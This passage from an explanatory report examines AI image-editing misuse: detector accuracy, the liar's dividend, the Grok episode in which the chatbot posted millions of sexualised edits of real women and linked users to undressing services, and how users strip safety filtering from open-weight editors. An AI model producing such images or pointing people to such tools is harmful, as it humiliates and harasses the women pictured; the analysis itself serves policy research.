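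Those studies used pictures made entirely by AI. For photographs with one altered area, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports that 153 people were right 63.8% of the time. Two commercial detectors were more than 90% accurate on ordinary edits of this kind but did little better than chance when only the edited area differed from the original. The detectors' published scores imply that, on the ordinary edits, they found 83% and 86% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 1% or fewer of the real photographs.

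Detectors do much worse on pictures from real hoaxes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors and AI models:

| Detector | Fakes found | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors (average) | 27.6% | 11.6% |
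| Six specialist AI models that explain their verdicts (average) | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| FakeVLM, the specialist that found the most fakes | 66.5% | 49.5% |

FakeVLM found more fakes than Gemini, but it also flagged half the real photographs, so its verdict is of little use to a newsroom. Gemini raised fewer false alarms, but if 1% of the pictures a newsroom checked were fake, only about 28% of those Gemini flagged would be fake.

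The surrounding post also helped the general-purpose models detect fakes. Of 126 fakes that came with captions or other text, Gemini detected 77.8% with the text and 60.3% without it. A caption or visible watermark can reveal that an image is fake, and the models sometimes recognized that an event had not happened.

Small edits remained the hardest to detect. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edits. Most detectors missed local changes even when they correctly accepted the original. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the weakness Nebioglu and colleagues found. Detection software is therefore a poor substitute for marks on edited photographs, the fakes that most need a substitute.

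### The liar's dividend

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit that a guilty person gets from the existence of fakes. Someone caught in a genuine photograph can plausibly claim that AI made it, because people know AI could have. Doubt can also arise without a lie, as when social media users wrongly suspected that a real photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell was AI-made.

Clark and Lewandowsky also put the deepfake warning on genuine videos, which gives some evidence of how well a false warning can discredit them. In their second experiment, 89.7% of people who saw the real bribery confession without a warning thought the man was guilty because of the video. With the false warning, this fell to 65.8%. In the third experiment, the corresponding figures for the vegan influencer were 83.3% and 78.9%, and the difference in average guilt ratings was not statistically significant. The groups had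 only 38 to 60 people each, so the true effect could be large or small.

In these experiments, the warning appeared to come from a platform. A denial from the accused person might be less convincing, since he has an obvious reason to lie. But a real politician could repeat his denial for weeks and have supporters who want to believe it.

In the second experiment, some people read only a general warning that deepfake videos exist. They were no more likely to think the real confession was fake, but they rated the man as less guilty. Even accurate public campaigns about deepfakes could therefore help liars.

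If someone falsely claims that a genuine photograph is fake, an incorrect AI label would support the claim, while a signed record from the camera would make it harder to sustain. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that YouTube has begun to show "Captured with a camera" on some videos with such a record. But many genuine photographs don't have one.

### Harms that a label can't address

A label can correct a false belief, but many edited pictures do harm even when viewers know they are fake. A fake nude labelled as fake still shows a recognisable woman naked to people she may know. In the Grok episode, many viewers knew that AI had made the pictures because the chatbot's own account posted them, but the women were still humiliated and harassed. For harms like this, a platform has to remove the picture or the editor has to refuse to make it. YouTube's policy is to remove some synthetic media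 "regardless of labeling", according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

A "made with AI" label may also fail to correct the mistake viewers are making. People who shared Grok's picture of the immigration agent without his mask could have known that AI had made it and still thought it showed his real face.

Social networks also can't label pictures that never pass through them, such as a photograph sent straight to an insurer or a fake kidnapping picture texted to a family. The insurer can still check for a watermark, but a frightened parent is unlikely to.

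### A test of the whole chain

To test how well marking works for edited photographs, researchers could take several hundred real pictures, make a small edit to each with popular editors, and post both versions to every large platform, along with cropped copies and screenshots. Checking the marks before and after posting would show where they disappear. The unedited versions would show how often platforms label genuine photographs by mistake.

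The effect on viewers is harder to measure from outside. A platform could show labels to a random half of its users, record what they actually shared, and ask a few of them what they believed, both at once and a week later. Some fakes would have to stay unlabelled for everyone, to show whether labels elsewhere make them more believable. To detect a gain as small as the 2.8 points that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found, with the usual 80% chance of success, each group would need about

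$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.821 \times 0.179 + 0.849 \times 0.151}{0.028^2} \approx 2{,}750$$

people, if each judged one picture. That is a large survey for a university but a very small one for a social network. If the labelled group believed fewer fakes and was no more trusting of the unlabelled ones, the case for marking would be much stronger. If the two effects cancelled out, better watermarks alone would not help, and platforms would first have to label far more of the fakes.

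## Do safeguards on popular services help when other tools remain?

Filters and marks work only where a provider applies them. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can turn to an undressing app or run an open-weight editor at home. Sceptics conclude that limits on hosted editors barely reduce misuse and mostly burden honest users by wrongly refusing some of their requests.

Supporters reply that much of the misuse is casual. Someone who types "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photograph may not bother to find an undressing site, upload the picture and pay. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, pointed out that Grok was free and had a built-in distribution system, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

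Both sides could be right about different people, so what matters is how much of the misuse moves. Suppose a restriction prevents $R$ harmful edits on one service and causes $D$ extra ones elsewhere. The net reduction is

$$R - D = R\,(1-d), \qquad d = \frac{D}{R}$$

Sceptics expect $d$ to be close to 1, and supporters expect it to be much lower. Nobody seems to have measured it for an image editor, but the Grok episode offers some clues.

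### Grok as a natural experiment

Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 pictures on X in the nine days before Elon Musk shared one of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on, about 14 times as many. Undressing apps and open-weight editors were available throughout, but millions of these pictures appeared only once Grok's editing was both easy to use and well known.

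The totals include harmless pictures. In AI Forensics' sample from around the end of December, about 43% of the pictures showed women in minimal attire. If that share held for the nine days before Musk's post, Grok made about 134,000 such pictures in those days, compared with at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions.

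Several things changed at once, so the growth can't be credited to any single cause. Musk's post and the outrage both publicized the trend. In online posts monitored by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, news coverage of fake intimate imagery rose from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). X's head of product also said a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, so some of the growth may have come from a busier site. Some may also have come from novelty that would have worn off anyway.

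The timing of X's editing button also matters, but accounts differ. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* that Musk announced the feature on 24 December, while other accounts date the one-click button to 29 December. If the earlier date is right, editing was already just as easy for seven of the nine days before Musk's post, so publicity probably did more to cause the surge. If the later date is right, editing became easier at almost the same time as the publicity began, and we can't separate their effects using the totals.

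Public posting probably also contributed to the trend, because other users could see from every Grok reply what to type. More than half of the abusive requests that CIR collected used similar or repeated wording. Some people may have copied one another, although a few prolific users repeating themselves would produce the same pattern.

### Was Grok bigger than the undressing sites?

Bloomberg's figure of about 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour from Grok comes from a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. According to the Bloomberg story carried by The Star, the top five other websites for such content "averaged 79" new undressing pictures an hour, which could mean 79 each or 79 combined. Both heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot (2026) treat 79 as the combined figure, but they were reporting the same analysis, so they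 don't confirm it independently. Grok posted about 85 times as many pictures as the five sites together if 79 is their combined figure, or about 17 times as many if each site averaged 79, for a total of 395 an hour.

Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for 24 hours, almost certainly a slip for the hourly figure. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would have posted about 160,000 sexualised pictures in a day. That is much closer to the estimate by Conger and colleagues, which works out at about 200,000 a day for women alone.

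A bigger problem is that Oh could count only publicly visible pictures. Grok published its pictures, whereas undressing services usually deliver theirs privately to the customer, so her figure of 79 probably leaves out most of what those services made. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures or videos. The ten most popular had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 75,000 an hour. If one visit in eleven produced a picture, these ten sites would have matched Grok's hourly rate. Oh's comparison is therefore good evidence that Grok published far more of these pictures than other sites did, but not that it made more of them.

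### After the January restrictions

The number of pictures fell significantly once X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, though Conger and colleagues give no figure. AI Forensics data allow a rough estimate. Verified users accounted for 22% of the earlier pictures, so if they had carried on as before and nobody had newly subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. The share of pictures showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to under 10%. Together, these two changes would leave roughly 4% of the earlier number of minimal-attire pictures. This estimate is only illustrative, but it suggests that the drop on X was large.

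Requests also fell. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. People still posted over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Most people had evidently given up asking in public, but the request counts can't show whether they lost interest or went elsewhere.

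After X's restrictions, the nearest alternative was Grok's own website and app, which still made explicit pictures. Some users may have looked for other tools. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Patane describes X users asking Grok which app had made a picture, or which was best at it. Grok named and linked to undressing services. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted a new tool or were promoting one.

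CIR argues that even basic safeguards work, because people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana "far less visibly" than Grok. But those services don't automatically post their pictures on a social network, so their misuse would be less visible even if it were just as common.

### What happened when sites, apps and payments were cut off

The closest study of displacement concerns MrDeepFakes, a large website where people shared sexual deepfakes, mainly of celebrities. The site lost a service provider and closed in early May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what happened next on three other forums: 4chan's Adult Requests board and two unnamed sites.

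To estimate what would have happened without these events, they used a synthetic control. For each section devoted to sexual fakes, they combined sections for other pornography into a weighted average that had followed the same path before the closure. They then calculated the gap in each week $t$:

$$\text{gap}_t = y_t - \sum_j w_j\,x_{j,t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of posts in the section for fakes, $x_{j,t}$ is the number in comparison section $j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. If the closure and the Act had no effect, the gap should stay near zero.

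4chan averaged 3,294 extra posts a week, the first unnamed site averaged 737, and the second site's section for AI-made pictures averaged 103. The second site's sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change.

The closure therefore did not reduce activity on these forums, but it's much less clear that MrDeepFakes' members caused the increase. According to the study, MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week. The first unnamed site alone gained more than five times that, so most of the growth must have come from something else. Better AI tools are a plausible cause, since they would increase posts in the sections for fakes but not in the comparison sections. The rise on the first site also began in mid-March, before either event, and an outage took 4chan offline for much of late April.

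The study also ended in September 2025, before the Act's 48-hour removal rule took effect, so it did not test enforcement. Regular users of a deepfake forum are probably more determined than someone who tags Grok on impulse. The results are a reason to doubt that closing one forum will achieve much, but they are weaker evidence about filters in a popular chatbot.

Traffic to undressing sites did not fall over the same months. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Visits to ClothOff's main domain were more than double their average for December 2024 to May 2025, so the other nine sites together probably lost visits. This suggests customers switch between sites fairly easily.

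Removing apps from stores has worked only temporarily. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer brought them up in June. In October, the Tech Transparency Project could still download dozens of them.

Sellers have found ways around payment blocks too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites closely and found card payments routed through cryptocurrency services, and at least four sites that accepted Telegram Stars, a messaging app's currency that people can buy through Apple and Google. One site recruited people to collect customers' money through their personal payment accounts. These arrangements let sellers stay in business, but they may also put off impatient customers. Sellers don't publish the sales figures from before and after a block that would show how many.

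Advertising bans may have a limited immediate effect. Only 2.7% of visits to the ten most popular sites came from display adverts and 3.6% from links on social networks, while 52.5% were direct and 25% came from unpaid search results. But someone who first arrives through an advert can return directly, so these shares understate how much advertising helps the sellers.

### Safeguards for open-weight editors

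An open-weight editor has no provider that can cut a user off. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied which models people use to make sexual fakes, collecting 24,105 fakes from 4chan's Adult Requests board over 41 days from late January 2026. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic pictures to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. The researchers did not attribute the 2,363 pictures in which someone had undressed a person in an otherwise real photograph, because the detector often mistakes these for real. The shares leave out these pictures, which are the most like those from an image editor.

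The board's output is about 590 items a day, compared with roughly 160,000 from Grok at the height of the surge. Other forums and private use would add an unknown amount, but the difference fits the view that people make more fakes when the tools are convenient. People without the skill to make a fake can still get one by posting a photograph on the board and asking someone else to make it. More than half of the board's items (55.8%) showed people who were not celebrities.

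Before releasing an editor, a developer can filter explicit pictures out of the training data so that the model never learns to draw them well. Wan's developers reported doing this. But users can undo the filtering with further training, and people still used Wan to make most of the videos on the board. Filtering makes more work only for the first person who undoes it, because everyone else can download that person's version.

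A developer can also train the model to avoid harmful edits, for example by keeping people clothed. This should stop some people who use the model as released. But the training has the same weakness as filtering, because users can change the weights that store it. Cui and colleagues did not compare models with and without such training, so their counts can't show how long it lasts.

Licence terms do little to restrain people who use a model privately, because the developer can't see what they make. A licence is more useful against a company that builds an undressing app on the model, because the company has a business to lose.

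Hosting sites can remove harmful variants of a model. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025. About 5,000 of these models reportedly moved to another host, Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Cui and colleagues found 1,451 explicit variants through links shared on 4chan, nearly all of them on a single archive site. Of the models they found on the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

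Removal probably fails less often than that 63% suggests. The archive exists to preserve deleted models, and the researchers counted only links that worked, so they would have missed any variant that a host had successfully wiped out. Removal also makes variants harder for a casual user to find. But the result supports the researchers' advice that hosts concentrate on stopping harmful variants before they are published.

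Who is protected depends on which variants the hosts block. About 60% of the explicit variants imitated a specific person, nearly always a female celebrity. Blocking those would do little to protect a schoolgirl or a colleague, who is at more risk from a general undressing variant that needs only one photograph.

There is still a serious case for releasing editors openly. People can edit medical photographs or evidence of abuse without sending them to a company, and artists can do lawful work that a hosted service's filter would block. Researchers also need the model files, for instance to develop photo immunisation. Nobody can recall the older editors that people have already downloaded, so withholding a new one prevents only the additional harm it would cause. That harm could still be large if the new editor is much easier to use or runs on an ordinary home computer.

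### Data that would settle the question

X could answer much of this from its own records by counting sexual requests and finished pictures each day, separately for Grok's public account, website and app. Those counts would show how many users stopped in January and how many moved to a less restricted part of the same service.

Researchers could use the national blocks on Grok in January to measure movement to other companies' tools. If visits to undressing sites from Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines rose relative to visits from neighbouring countries during the blocks, and fell again afterwards, some users had probably switched. Researchers could run a similar test in Minnesota, because its undressing ban was in force for only two months. The estimates of both $R$ and $D$ would need to allow for people who evaded these limits with software that hides their location.

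The counts would also have to record what kind of picture people made and who saw it, because counting every picture as one edit would miss much of what matters to the woman pictured. Someone who can no longer get a bikini picture of her from Grok might use an app to make a nude, then show it to nobody or send it to her whole school.

For open-weight editors, researchers could apply different safeguards to copies of the same model and have independent testers try to undo them under controlled conditions. They could record how much time, skill and computing power the testers needed. After a model's release, they could also track how soon a working harmful variant appeared and how many people downloaded it before and after hosts removed it.
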